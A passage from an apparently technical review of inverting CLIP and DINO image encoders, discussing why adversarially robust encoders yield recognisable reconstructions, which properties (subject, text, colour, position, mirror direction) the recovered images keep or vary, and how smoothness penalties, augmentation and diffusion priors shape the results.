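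In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) offer a more direct check using a different inversion method. They trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into pictures. The decoder produces each picture in one pass, without searching through the encoder's gradients. If clean activations contained little information about the picture, no decoder could reconstruct it well from them.

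Rojas-Gomez and colleagues used AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier, and trained the decoders to minimise pixel error. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.45 with the ordinary network and 0.51 with the robust one. Squared pixel error was roughly 40 per cent lower with the robust network. Robust activations are thus easier to decode, but the difference is far smaller than that between noise and a picture. The activations came from an intermediate layer with 9,216 numbers that keeps some of the picture's layout, so a final embedding of 640 numbers may hold much less information. The decoder had also learned from photographs what pictures usually look like.

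Rojas-Gomez and colleagues then added a second training term that rewarded the decoder for pictures whose activations matched those of the original. Structural similarity fell to 0.10 for the ordinary AlexNet and to 0.28 for the robust one. This result fits the attack account, because the new term also rewards meaningless patterns that produce matching activations. But the ordinary version of VGG-16, a larger classifier, still reached 0.47 with both terms, so the damage depends on the network.

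### Why the changes look like the reference

The toy encoder explains why fine patterns disappear from the recovered image, but not why a spaniel appears in their place, since a network that ignores fine patterns could still respond to meaningless blobs.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, which a small perturbation can change, and gives more weight to robust ones, which are more likely to correspond to meaningful content. Their hypothesis is about agreement with human judgements, but it extends naturally to inversion. In support, they cite earlier work in which robust networks relied more on shape, as people do, and ordinary ones more on texture. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the categories networks assign, not the images that share an embedding.

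Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to give a network some of the invariances of human vision, since people don't notice small changes to an image either. They observe that this training also alters the network's behaviour on images far from the training photographs, so invariance to small changes cannot be the whole explanation.

Another line of work starts from the gradients. Each step of the search follows a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so if those rows look like static, the result will too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the loss gradients of adversarially trained classifiers highlight features that matter to people, whereas ordinary networks needed extra techniques to produce similar results. Researchers now call these perceptually aligned gradients. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022)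 illustrates them with large targeted attacks on small classifiers. The attacks added features of the target category to a picture only when the classifier was robust.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found perceptually aligned gradients in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over many noisy copies of a picture. The effect is therefore not limited to adversarial training. Training for aligned gradients also seems to make networks more robust, according to work cited in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). Still, the alignment of gradients mostly restates what needs explaining, since a sum of gradients that look like pictures can be expected to look like a picture too.

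*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes an explanation based on the geometry of natural images. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and this part is often called the image manifold. Some changes to a photograph stay on the manifold and produce another plausible photograph, while others leave it. On this account, a network's gradients look meaningful when it is robust to changes that leave the manifold, because the changes it still responds to are those that turn one plausible picture into another.

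Ordinary training gives no such robustness. If no photograph contained the toy encoder's pattern, the factor could be 1 or 1,000 without changing any photograph's embedding. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts a related 2021 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because it trains the network on pictures with the pattern added.

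The manifold account and the idea of suppressed features differ over whether real photographs contain the faint patterns. If they do, and the patterns help to identify objects, the clean encoder has learned something useful that adversarial training removes. Engstrom and colleagues mention earlier evidence that adversarial perturbations may change such features. If photographs lack the patterns, the clean encoder's strong response to them is an accident, and removing it should not reduce accuracy. The robust ResNet-50's drop from 76.1 to 57.9 per cent on untouched ImageNet photographs suggests that adversarial training removed some useful features too, though it is also a harder task for a network of the same size.

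As evidence for the manifold account, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* notes that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble the score of a diffusion model. The score is the direction in which this kind of image generator would change a noisy picture to make it more natural. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* adds examples from attacks that try to reconstruct faces from a network trained to recognise people. More robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients, and those of the adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to define a distance between images, on the grounds that their gradients follow the manifold, so it applies the manifold account but does not independently test it.

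*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports much less agreement between robust networks and natural images. It takes the region of inputs that a network accepts as a given class, finds the main directions in which that region extends, and compares them with the main directions of variation in natural images. The overlap was no better than chance for ordinary networks and increased with robustness, but it was only slightly above chance even for the most robust networks. This doesn't refute the geometric account, because straight directions describe a curved manifold only crudely, but it does suggest that robust networks still accept a vast range of unnatural images. The face-like gradients are compatible with that because they come from a single search, whose path passes through very few of the images that a network would accept.

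## What the recovered images keep and what they vary

Croce and colleagues found that inverting a robust CLIP encoder recovers the reference image's subject, colours, structure and even small text. They consider this remarkable because the embedding has only 640 numbers and the optimisation is simple. Images from the TeCoA version of CLIP were slightly sharper than those from the FARE version. Images from robust DINO showed the features of the reference but often had a pattern of square patches, which Croce and colleagues attribute to the vision transformer's large input patches.

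They also repeated the search with different random seeds, using the FARE version of CLIP. The images recovered for one reference differed mainly by small translations and sometimes a horizontal flip. They conclude that the encoder seems to capture the meaning of a picture and ignore other aspects, as people do.

### Two comparisons

Comparing a recovered image with its reference shows what the inversion recovered, and comparing images recovered from different seeds shows what can change while the embedding stays almost the same. Either comparison alone can mislead.

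A single recovered image can match the reference by chance. If the reference spaniel faces left and the search is equally likely to produce either direction, half of all single runs will agree with the reference by luck, as one of the two runs with the two-pixel encoder did. Even three runs will all face left one time in eight. Comparing only the images from different seeds can also mislead, because they may look alike for reasons unrelated to the embedding. Every run uses the same radius and the same grey start, so all the images may come out pale, and someone without the reference might think that the embedding records a pale picture.

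| Recovered against reference | Recovered against recovered | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The embedding records the property | Subject |
| Different | Same | The recipe or the architecture imposes it | Paleness, square patches |
| Sometimes the same | Different | The property is free to vary | Direction the spaniel faces |

The first row has an exception. A grey wall may come back grey in every run simply because the search started from grey.

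The square patches probably belong in the second row, although Croce and colleagues varied the seed only for CLIP. The first layer of their DINO encoder processes each patch of 16 by 16 pixels separately, so the gradient reaches a pixel only through its own patch, and nothing in that layer makes colours line up across a border. ConvNeXt also begins with separate blocks, but of only 4 by 4 pixels, so any seams would be much finer. The two encoders were also trained differently, which is another possible cause. Croce and colleagues also made a robust CLIP vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and inverting it would show whether the squares come from the architecture.

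The paper doesn't explain why the TeCoA images are sharper. The TeCoA encoder may be more robust, and a more robust encoder should leave less fine pattern in the recovered image. When the reference pictures in the NIGHTS test were attacked, the TeCoA encoder still agreed with people in 81.9 per cent of cases and the FARE encoder in 74.3 per cent. The sharper images are not necessarily more faithful, however, and TeCoA does less than FARE to preserve the original embeddings.

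Even with both comparisons, a property that varies across seeds may still affect the encoder's output, because changes in other properties can cancel its effect. Two recovered spaniels that face opposite ways may also differ in size, lighting or background, and these differences could offset the effect of the flip. For example, suppose an encoder takes a picture's brightness and adds 0.1 if the dog faces right or subtracts 0.1 if it faces left. A flip changes the output by 0.2, so the encoder is sensitive to it. Yet inversion can return a dog facing the wrong way, because changing the brightness by 0.2 restores the match.

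The robust encoders' average similarity is 1.00 to two decimals, so it is at least 0.995, which corresponds to a distance d of at most 0.07. If an exact flip of the reference lowered the similarity to 0.95, its distance would be 0.22, about three times that limit. A search that produced a flipped dog would have to offset that with changes elsewhere in the picture. Testing whether the encoder ignores flips themselves requires flipping a picture, changing nothing else and measuring how far the embedding moves. The measurements below use this method, or something close to it, on clean encoders. The results should carry over to robust encoders to some extent, because FARE keeps the robust encoder close to the clean one.

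### Subjects and text

Encoding a picture's subject helps CLIP match the picture to its caption, since captions usually name the subject. Captions also often repeat the lettering in a picture. A book cover's caption is likely to give the title, and a shopfront's caption is likely to give the shop's name. If a training batch contains twenty book covers, the titles are the surest way to match the covers to their captions.

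The embedding is small, but it can still store a word. Specifying a sequence of ten letters takes 47 bits, and the embedding has 20,480, which is more than enough even though a network can't use all of them.

Several experiments confirm that CLIP can read text in images. Radford and colleagues found that it recognised words cropped from photographs about as well as an earlier text-reading system. It did noticeably worse on handwritten digits and street-view house numbers, and seemed to do poorly with repeated characters and blurry, low-resolution pictures. Small lettering in a 224 by 224 pixel picture also has low resolution, so its reappearance in the recovered images is more surprising than a large headline's would be.

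Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the Stroop test from psychology, in which the name of one colour appears in ink of another. They combined ten colour words with ten inks and asked CLIP to choose among captions. In the 90 pictures where word and ink disagreed, CLIP picked the right word 97.8 per cent of the time but the right ink only about 20 per cent. The result held on 23,338 pictures with varied backgrounds and brightness, with 99.5 per cent of the words and 15.9 per cent of the inks correct.

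They then scrambled the letters into nonsense words and kept the font, size, position and ink the same. CLIP now chose the ink colour about 78 per cent of the time. The word's meaning, and not just the presence of letters, had therefore moved the embedding away from the ink colour.

An embedding could record a word's meaning without recording its letters. Inverting an embedding that contained only the idea of a bakery might produce a picture of loaves. It might also produce the word BAKERY even if the reference had no sign, because writing the word could be an efficient way to raise the similarity. Attackers already exploit this by adding a written word to a picture so that CLIP classifies the picture by the word instead of the object. For legible text in a recovered image to be good evidence that the embedding records text, the same words must therefore appear in the reference, and references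 without text must produce images without it.

Work on these attacks suggests a way to find out where the text comes from. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads that carry information about lettering. Attention heads are the components through which a transformer combines information from different patches. Suppressing these heads improved object recognition under attack by up to 46.9 per cent and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1 per cent. If someone did the same to a robust CLIP transformer and then inverted it, the recovered images should show the objects with fainter lettering.

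An encoder may be able to keep lettering without training on captions. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested how well encoders preserve the shape of words and found that DINOv3, which learns without captions, did about as well as CLIP. DINOv2 kept this information in its earlier layers but not in its final ones.

### Colour

Captions mention colours less reliably than they mention subjects, but often enough that recording colour helps CLIP match images with captions. CLIP's original training also doesn't teach it to ignore colour changes, as DINO's does. But even an encoder that has learned to ignore moderate colour jitter could still distinguish a red bus from a green one.

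In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) altered 13,312 pictures from the web in nine ways and measured how far the embeddings of a CLIP vision transformer moved. Changing brightness and contrast by up to 20 per cent had little effect. The embeddings moved farther when saturation and hue were jittered as well, with each setting still limited to 0.2. Saturation and hue probably caused the extra movement, which fits the return of colours in the recovered images. Because brightness and contrast have little effect, a pale image would also match its reference more easily.

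Classification results also suggest that brightness and contrast matter little. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large CLIP encoder classified 68.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 66.3 per cent after changes in brightness, 67.3 per cent after changes in contrast and 60.1 per cent after defocus blur. With a DINOv2 encoder, accuracy fell from 86.6 per cent to 85.7 per cent with changes in brightness, 86.4 per cent with changes in contrast and 82.2 per cent with defocus blur. None of these changes altered the hue, and the size of each effect depends on how strong the experimenters made the change.

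CLIP records some colours better than others. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) made 440,000 pictures of a single shape on a plain background and tested whether a convolutional CLIP encoder could identify the shape's colour. When neither the shape nor the background was black, white or grey, the encoder was right 83 per cent of the time. When the shape was black, white or grey on a coloured background, it was right 0.15 per cent of the time and almost always gave the colour of the background. A grey object is a poor test of inversion because the search starts from grey. Black and white objects would be more informative because the search has to darken or brighten the picture to produce them.

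Choosing a caption shows only which description fits best, and an embedding may well record a colour even when the caption naming it isn't chosen. Teker and colleagues therefore also compared the embeddings of pictures directly. They used plain colours, grey words and coloured words, and measured the distance between every pair within each group as one minus the cosine similarity. Adding words to the plain colours increased these distances much more than adding colours to the grey words did. The ink in a Stroop picture covers only a few thin strokes, so this comparison probably understates the effect of colour on a picture of a red bus.

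Coloured lettering may be a problem, because the search first corrects the errors to which the encoder responds most strongly, and the shape of a word has a stronger effect than its colour. The word RED printed in blue might therefore come back legible but in an uncertain colour. Croce and colleagues found that colours return in whole pictures, but this doesn't settle whether the colour of lettering does.

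### Small shifts

A convolutional network such as ConvNeXt has a built-in tolerance for shifts. It turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each with its own list of features, and then averages the cells. The average doesn't depend on the order of the cells. If one feature has the strengths 0, 3, 1 and 0 along a row, the average is 1, and it is still 1 if the pattern moves one cell to the right.

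However, each cell corresponds to a step of 32 pixels, and smaller shifts can change the values within the cells. If a network reads only every second pixel of a striped pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, it gets 1 and 1. After a shift of one pixel, the pattern is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network gets 0 and 0. This effect, called aliasing, can make fine patterns appear or vanish as a picture moves.

Training on random crops also makes CLIP and DINO somewhat more tolerant of changes in position, because the same dog appears at different points in the frame. A vision transformer depends more on this learned tolerance, since it labels each patch with its position.

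Measurements of how well this works conflict. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports accuracies for a CLIP vision transformer trained on LAION-2B, the same collection of captioned web pictures used to train the CLIP encoder in the inversion experiments. It classified 59.7 per cent of pictures correctly when the backgrounds varied and 60.0 per cent when the object moved. But *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which moving a picture by one pixel changes its nearest neighbour, the picture with the most similar embedding, for both DINOv2 and an OpenCLIP encoder.

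Both results can hold at once. Two candidates may be almost equally close to a picture, so a tiny movement of its embedding changes which is nearer. Average accuracy can stay the same despite large movements, as long as errors in one direction cancel those in the other. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a random shift left 91.4 per cent of an ordinary transformer classifier's ImageNet predictions unchanged, but choosing the worst shift for each picture lowered its accuracy from 82.0 to 70.9 per cent. A version designed to avoid aliasing kept 99.5 per cent of its predictions under random shifts.

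Adversarial training doesn't directly teach an encoder to tolerate shifts. Shifting an image by one pixel can change pixel values at a black-white border by 255, whereas the attacks used in training change each value by at most 4. Robust encoders' outputs may still change less under small shifts, because the training weakens their response to the fine patterns that cause aliasing. If so, part of the variation in the recovered images would come from the robust training rather than from the original CLIP.

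### Mirror flips

A network has to learn to tolerate flips during training, because averaging the cells does not make it ignore them. A mirror image changes the contents of each cell as well as their order, and a filter that responds to a dog's nose pointing left may not respond to one pointing right.

The captions do little to make CLIP record which way a subject faces. "A spaniel on a lawn" fits the photograph and its mirror image equally well, and spaniels on the web face both ways, so training pulls both kinds of picture towards the same texts. Captions that mention left or right counteract this, and Mason and colleagues argue that they lead CLIP to preserve information about orientation, but such captions are rare.

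DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn to ignore flips more directly than CLIP does, because their training mirrors some of the views that the network has to match. CLIP's usual training only crops images. The ConvNeXt encoder that Croce and colleagues used may be an exception, since its name in OpenCLIP ends in "augreg", a label for extra augmentation and regularisation. If mirrored training views matter more than captions, flipped images should be recovered more often from robust DINO than from robust CLIP. The existing results can't test this, because the seeds were varied only for CLIP.

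Dahal and colleagues found that a horizontal flip was among the changes that moved CLIP's embeddings least. Combining a shift of up to 6 per cent of the picture's width, a rescaling of up to 10 per cent and a rotation of up to 15 degrees moved the embeddings more. The flip result agrees with the earlier finding by Fu and colleagues that flipping the reference image hardly affected how well their tuned measure agreed with people.

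Turning a picture upside down has a much larger effect than mirroring it. *Concept Regions Matter* reports accuracies for eleven encoders, all either CLIP models or close relatives with a different training loss. Under horizontal flips, the accuracies were all within 1.4 percentage points of those for varied backgrounds. Under vertical flips, they were 10 to 24 points lower.

DINOv2 shows a similar contrast between shifts and vertical flips. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a test in which a simple classifier labels the regions of a picture from the features of its patches. The overlap with the correct regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.762 for unaltered pictures, 0.760 for pictures shifted sideways so that they wrapped around the edge, and 0.476 for pictures flipped vertically. The test used patch features, not the single embedding that inversion tries to match.

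In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine similarity between letters and their rotated copies stayed high up to about 30 degrees of rotation and then declined, most steeply for DINOv2.

These results fit the changes Croce and colleagues reported across seeds, which include horizontal flips but no upside-down or strongly rotated pictures. In photographs, dogs face left and right equally often but are rarely upside down. However, starting from a grey image and the encoder's training on upright pictures could also produce this pattern, even if some upside-down images had the right embedding.

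### A picture with a word in it

The two main findings predict different results for a picture that contains both an object and a word. Suppose the reference shows a spaniel on the left and a sign reading BAKERY on the right. Mirroring the picture gives an equally good spaniel but an unreadable sign. If recovered images always preserve small text, none of them should be a plain mirror image of this reference. But the text should be mirrored in about half of them if the encoder always treats a picture and its mirror image as equivalent.

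Three results are plausible. The lettering might fix the direction of the whole picture, so the spaniel always faces the original way. The whole picture might flip, with the letters reversed, which would show that the encoder hardly distinguishes writing from mirror writing. Or the spaniel and the sign might change places while the word stays readable. The recovered image would then not be a mirror image, and the embedding would record the dog and the word but not their arrangement.

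Mason and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They made 20,000 pairs of pictures each for common English words, random letters and characters in an artificial font. The second picture in each pair showed the same string rotated, and in half of the pairs it was also mirrored. They trained a small classifier to tell from the two embeddings whether the string was mirrored. The final layers of CLIP and DINOv3 still contained enough information for this task, which makes the fully mirrored picture less likely than the other two results.

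Still, a trained classifier can detect a difference that barely affects the cosine similarity. The experimenters also averaged the outputs for all the patches, and accuracy dropped considerably when they instead used the single summary element that normally serves as a transformer's embedding. Some evidence also points the other way. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) raises the possibility that CLIP encoders fine-tuned to judge whether two shapes are the same also accept mirrored shapes, without being trained to.

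A direct test needs four versions of each picture: the original, a copy with only the word mirrored, a copy with everything mirrored, and a copy with everything except the word mirrored. Comparing the copies' embeddings with the original's would separate the effect of mirroring the word from the effect of mirroring the rest. If the encoder ignores the direction of objects but not of letters, the fully mirrored copy should be farther from the original than the copy with everything except the word mirrored. A sign reading TOOT would be a useful control because it looks the same in a mirror.

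### What to count

Croce and colleagues base their descriptions of what returns and what varies on their own inspection of selected examples. They do not report a score for the text or a count of the flips. The cosine similarities they report for 100 COCO photographs measure how well the embeddings match, but not which visible properties match.

For text, people who haven't seen the reference could transcribe the lettering in the recovered image. The score would be the number of letters to insert, delete or replace to make the transcription match the original text, divided by the length of the original. Reading BAKFRY for BAKERY would be one error in six. Readers tend to complete familiar words, so the test should include random strings too, in several sizes. It also needs references without text, to catch lettering that the search has added.

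Measuring how often recovered images are flipped requires many seeds for each reference. A program could compare each recovered image with the reference and the reference's mirror image, allowing for small shifts, and record which is closer. With 20 seeds and no preference for either direction, between 6 and 14 of the images should be flipped in about 96 per cent of cases. A count of 3 would suggest a preference for the original direction but would still show that flipped matches exist. Nearly symmetrical pictures would have to be excluded.

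The same alignment would give the size of the shifts in pixels and allow the colours to be compared point by point. Hue is a better measure than saturation because the radius can make an image pale. *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (2020) provides a way to measure the encoder's own sensitivity to shifts. It moves a cut-out object to every position on a white background, in one-pixel steps, and compares the embeddings with those at five fixed positions. Running this test on the clean and robust versions of the same encoder would show how much of the tolerance to shifts comes from adversarial training.

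## What assumptions about natural images add to the picture

Most encoders in use are clean, and a plain search through a clean encoder returns noise. An experimenter who wants a legible picture can add an image prior, which is an assumption about what natural images look like. The prior can be as weak as a preference for smooth colour or as strong as an image generator trained on a vast collection of photographs. In either case, part of the recovered image comes from the prior and not from the embedding. A viewer who can't tell which part is which may think the encoder recorded details that the prior added.

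Many priors take the form of a penalty R(x), which is small for natural-looking images and large for others. The search then minimises

mismatch(x) + λ·R(x),

where the mismatch measures how far the embedding of x is from the target and λ sets the weight of the prior. The name comes from statistics. If exp(−λR(x)) stands for how probable an image is before anyone has seen the embedding, and exp(−mismatch(x)) for how well it fits the embedding, then minimising the sum finds the most probable image given the embedding.

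The toy encoder that returns x₁ + x₂ + 100·x₃ shows how a prior can help or mislead. As before, a search from pixel values of 0.1 and 0.5 reaches the target output of 1 almost entirely by adding the faint pattern, x₃. If we add a penalty on x₃², any match that contains the pattern is still penalized, so the search continues until the pattern fades and the pixels make up the difference, ending at (0.3, 0.7). An encoder that ignored the pattern would give the same result, even though this one still responds to the pattern 100 times as strongly as to a pixel.

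A penalty on (x₁ − x₂)² favours smooth pictures. With it added, every search ends at plain grey, (0.5, 0.5), wherever it starts. The grey picture's encoding matches the reference's perfectly and the picture is free of noise, but the reference was (0.8, 0.2). The penalty has hidden an invariance, because the grey result doesn't show that the encoder treats the reference, its mirror image and plain grey as the same.

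### Penalising roughness

Better-looking pictures were only one reason Mahendran and Vedaldi brought such penalties to the inversion of deep networks. Earlier work had shown that adversarial noise can make the descriptions of any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing images. Such noise is very unlikely in natural images, so restricting the search to natural images better matches the conditions under which people use an encoder.

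Nobody can write down exactly which images are natural. Mahendran and Vedaldi used two rough substitutes and minimised

‖φ(σx) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λ₁·R₁(x) + λ₂·R₂(x).

Here φ₀ is the target, and σ is the average length of a natural image, which allows x itself to have a length of about 1. R₁ subtracts the mean from the image and adds up the sixth powers of the resulting values, which discourages extreme ones. R₂ is the total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ:

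R₂(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2).

The sum runs over all pixel positions (i, j), and over the three colour channels if the picture is in colour.

In a single channel of 224 by 224 pixels, with β = 2, a sharp edge between black and white running from top to bottom has a penalty of 224. A faint checkerboard whose values lie 8 steps out of 255 above and below grey has a penalty of about 395. The penalty is thus higher for faint fine patterns than for bold outlines, and a search through a clean encoder tends to produce fine patterns.

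The exponent β determines how the penalty for a sharp edge compares with the penalty for a gradual change. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty. If the same change takes ten equal steps, it adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 with β = 1, but only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 with β = 2. With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in the recovered images, at the points where the network samples its input. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the picture, because blur was now penalized much less than a sharp edge. Their images are therefore soft partly because of this choice of β.

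Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of the 20 layers of a version of AlexNet for 100 photographs, using three strengths of the total-variation penalty. They measured the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of different photographs. For the last layer, which has 1,000 numbers, the mismatch was 5.3 per cent with the weakest penalty, 5.9 per cent with one ten times as strong and 8.5 per cent with one a hundred times as strong. The picture could therefore be made legible with little loss of accuracy. With a very weak penalty, the match was good but the image barely resembled a natural one.

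For the first layer, the same hundredfold increase raised the mismatch from 10.0 to 40.8 per cent. The first layer records fine detail, so a smooth image can't match it, whereas the last layer has smooth matches almost as good as the rough ones.

Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted meaningful pictures, so they chose the strength of the smoothing penalty for each layer partly by eye, and used the strongest penalty for the deepest layers. The pictures from those layers lacked detail, so Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the network keeps only a sketch of the objects, which is enough for classification. But smoothing also removes detail, so the pictures alone cannot establish that the network discarded it. Weakening the penalty doesn't resolve this, because the inversion then produces noise.

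Features of a reconstruction that the penalty discourages are better evidence. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the deepest layers for a photograph of a flamingo, they got several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Every additional outline raises the total variation, so the copies must have appeared despite the penalty. The network apparently responds to the presence of flamingo parts without recording how many there are or where they are.

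Many of their recovered images also contained large green areas. The penalty treats all three colour channels alike, and the green persisted as they gradually removed the penalty, so they attribute the green to the network. They confirmed this on ten more photographs that contained no green patches. Because the green came from neither the prior nor the reference, ruling out the prior isn't enough to show that the embedding recorded a property of the reference.

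Varying the strength of the prior is an easy test that any such experiment could include. The choice of prior affects how the pictures look, and Nanda and colleagues found that it can also change how well a network is judged to agree with people.

### Matching many altered copies at once

A photograph of a bird still shows a bird after a slight rotation or a change of colour. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation as a prior for inverting clean CLIP encoders. At each step, the program makes a batch of randomly altered copies of the current image, then adjusts the image to bring the embeddings of all the copies closer to the embedding of a text prompt. The alterations include rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 10 per cent, rescaling by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2, changes of colour and, half of the time, added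 noise.

Kazemi and colleagues also penalised total variation and the sum of the absolute pixel values. They began with an image 64 pixels wide and enlarged it to 128 and then 224 pixels over 3,400 steps. The results were recognisable pictures, including one of a panda mixing chemicals.

The toy encoder shows why altered copies suppress noise. Suppose the faint pattern alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, and x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two large areas. A shift by one pixel reverses the pattern but hardly affects the large areas. The encoder then returns x₁ + x₂ + 100·x₃ for the original and x₁ + x₂ − 100·x₃ for the shifted copy. The average is x₁ + x₂, so adding the pattern doesn't help a search that uses both copies equally. Adversarial training has a similar effect on the recovered image, but it changes the encoder rather than the search.

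In CLIPAG, a method published in 2023, Ganz and Elad matched altered copies of the picture to a text prompt with a CLIP encoder they had adversarially fine-tuned. Either the altered copies or the fine-tuning could explain the legible pictures. Croce and colleagues separated the two by applying the CLIPAG settings to clean CLIP as well as to their robust versions. They used 32 copies per step, with altered colours, shifts and blanked-out areas, and ran the search for 1,000 steps. With these settings, clean CLIP gave interpretable pictures, but the robust encoders still gave better ones, with much less fine noise. These tests also used text prompts, so they don't show how much of a reference photograph could be recovered.

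Croce and colleagues nevertheless prefer the plain search, because a program that compares two pictures normally encodes each one once, without altered copies. Averaging over copies creates a different measure of similarity, so the recovered pictures show what that measure treats as the same. In the toy example, two images that differ only by 0.01 in the strength of the pattern have the same average output, but their ordinary outputs differ by 1. The objection is sound if the goal is to understand the distance in use, though it matters less if the goal is only to learn what information the encoder holds.

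The alterations also limit what the experiment can show about invariance. If the search matches copies shifted in every direction, averaging weakens any preference for one position, so the result can't show whether the encoder itself is insensitive to shifts. Similarly, adding mirror flips would make it impossible to tell whether the encoder distinguishes an image from its mirror image. An experimenter who wants to study an invariance must therefore leave out the corresponding alteration.

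When the target doesn't specify a detail, the encoder's learned associations can supply it. Kazemi and colleagues inverted the prompt "A successful student in university" 100 times, and a second CLIP model classified 98 per cent of the people in the results as men. The second model may share the first's bias, but neither smoothness nor tolerance of rotation favours men, so this detail probably came from CLIP. Kazemi and colleagues warn that CLIP may not behave this way when people use it for purposes other than making pictures.

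They also inverted "A big dog chasing a small kitten" and got a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP seems to have kept the animals and the sizes but not which size went with which animal. However, the text encoder could have lost this pairing, and a photograph of the same scene might give an embedding that preserves it.

### Drawing the picture with a small network

A prior can also be built into how the program stores the picture. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that adjusts the weights of a small network instead of pixels. The network, called an implicit neural representation, takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Its layers correspond to different levels of detail, and the search concentrates on the layers for broad shapes before those for fine texture.

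The network has more than 260,000 weights, while a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so storing the picture in the network doesn't reduce the number of adjustable values. The assumption about natural images lies mainly in the order of the search, which fits broad shapes before fine patterns. If the broad shapes have already closed most of the gap to the target, fine patterns can reduce it only a little further. When D'Orazio and colleagues let all the layers change together, stripes appeared almost at once and stayed.

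The full method adds several other priors. It averages over altered copies, starts from a blurred picture whose caption resembles the prompt, and draws the embedding towards those of real photographs. It trains the starting network so that small changes to its weights do little damage. For text prompts, it also rotates the target to correct for the systematic difference between CLIP's text and image embeddings.

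D'Orazio and colleagues removed some of these parts and measured the results on 1,000 captions. CLIPSIM is based on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its caption. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower value means the two sets are more alike.

| Version | CLIPSIM (higher is a closer match) | FID (lower is more natural) |
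|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.8 | 107.1 |
| Without protection of the starting weights | 43.0 | 121.0 |
| Without coarse-to-fine order or text correction | 46.4 | 111.3 |
| Without coarse-to-fine order or pull towards photographs | 49.5 | 119.7 |
| Without coarse-to-fine order | 30.5 | 185.1 |

Several of the priors thus made the pictures more natural but the match less close. The coarse-to-fine order is an exception, because removing it alone worsened both scores. In a larger comparison, the method of Kazemi and colleagues had a CLIPSIM of 61.4 and an FID of 140.1, against 38.6 and 72.5 for the full method. D'Orazio and colleagues call the higher similarity overfitting, which is fair if the aim is to produce attractive pictures. But someone studying which images an encoder treats as the same needs a close match, so a more attractive picture that matches less well is weaker evidence.

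D'Orazio and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each picture from its CLIP embedding, starting from a blurred copy of the original. They report that facial identity and composition survived, while fine details shifted or became distorted. Their usual settings blur the picture with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 pixels. This would remove small lettering and texture but leave the layout and main colours, so the reconstruction could have taken those from the blurred copy rather than the embedding. The paper shows only example reconstructions and does not report how closely their embeddings match those of the originals.

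Another of their experiments shows how much the starting picture can affect the result. They began with pictures of a lake, a dog in sunglasses or a city at night, and searched for images to match unrelated prompts such as a bowl of oranges. The subjects of the resulting images matched the prompts, but the starting picture affected the arrangement of the objects and, even more, the range of colours. A prompt rarely specifies layout or colour, so the embedding of a photograph might override the starting picture more thoroughly. Starting a reconstruction from a blurred copy of a different photograph would test this.

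### Steering an image generator

The strongest priors come from image generators, usually diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using what it has learned from a large collection of pictures. To produce a picture for a given embedding, one can either train a generator that takes embeddings as input or steer an already trained generator towards that embedding.

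unCLIP, the system that Ramesh and colleagues presented in 2022 and that became known as DALL-E 2, belongs to the trained kind. Its decoder receives a CLIP embedding at every step of the diffusion process. Repeated runs on the embedding of one photograph, each with new noise, give variations of that photograph. An experimenter can compare them with the reference and with each other, like images recovered from different seeds.

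The decoder can make an embedding seem to record more or less than it does. It has learned which pictures usually accompany an embedding, so it can supply a detail that the embedding lacks, and the detail will often be right because it is typical. It may also have learned to ignore something that the embedding does record, which would then vary between reconstructions as if the encoder were invariant to it. It will rarely return static, even if most images with the same embedding are static.

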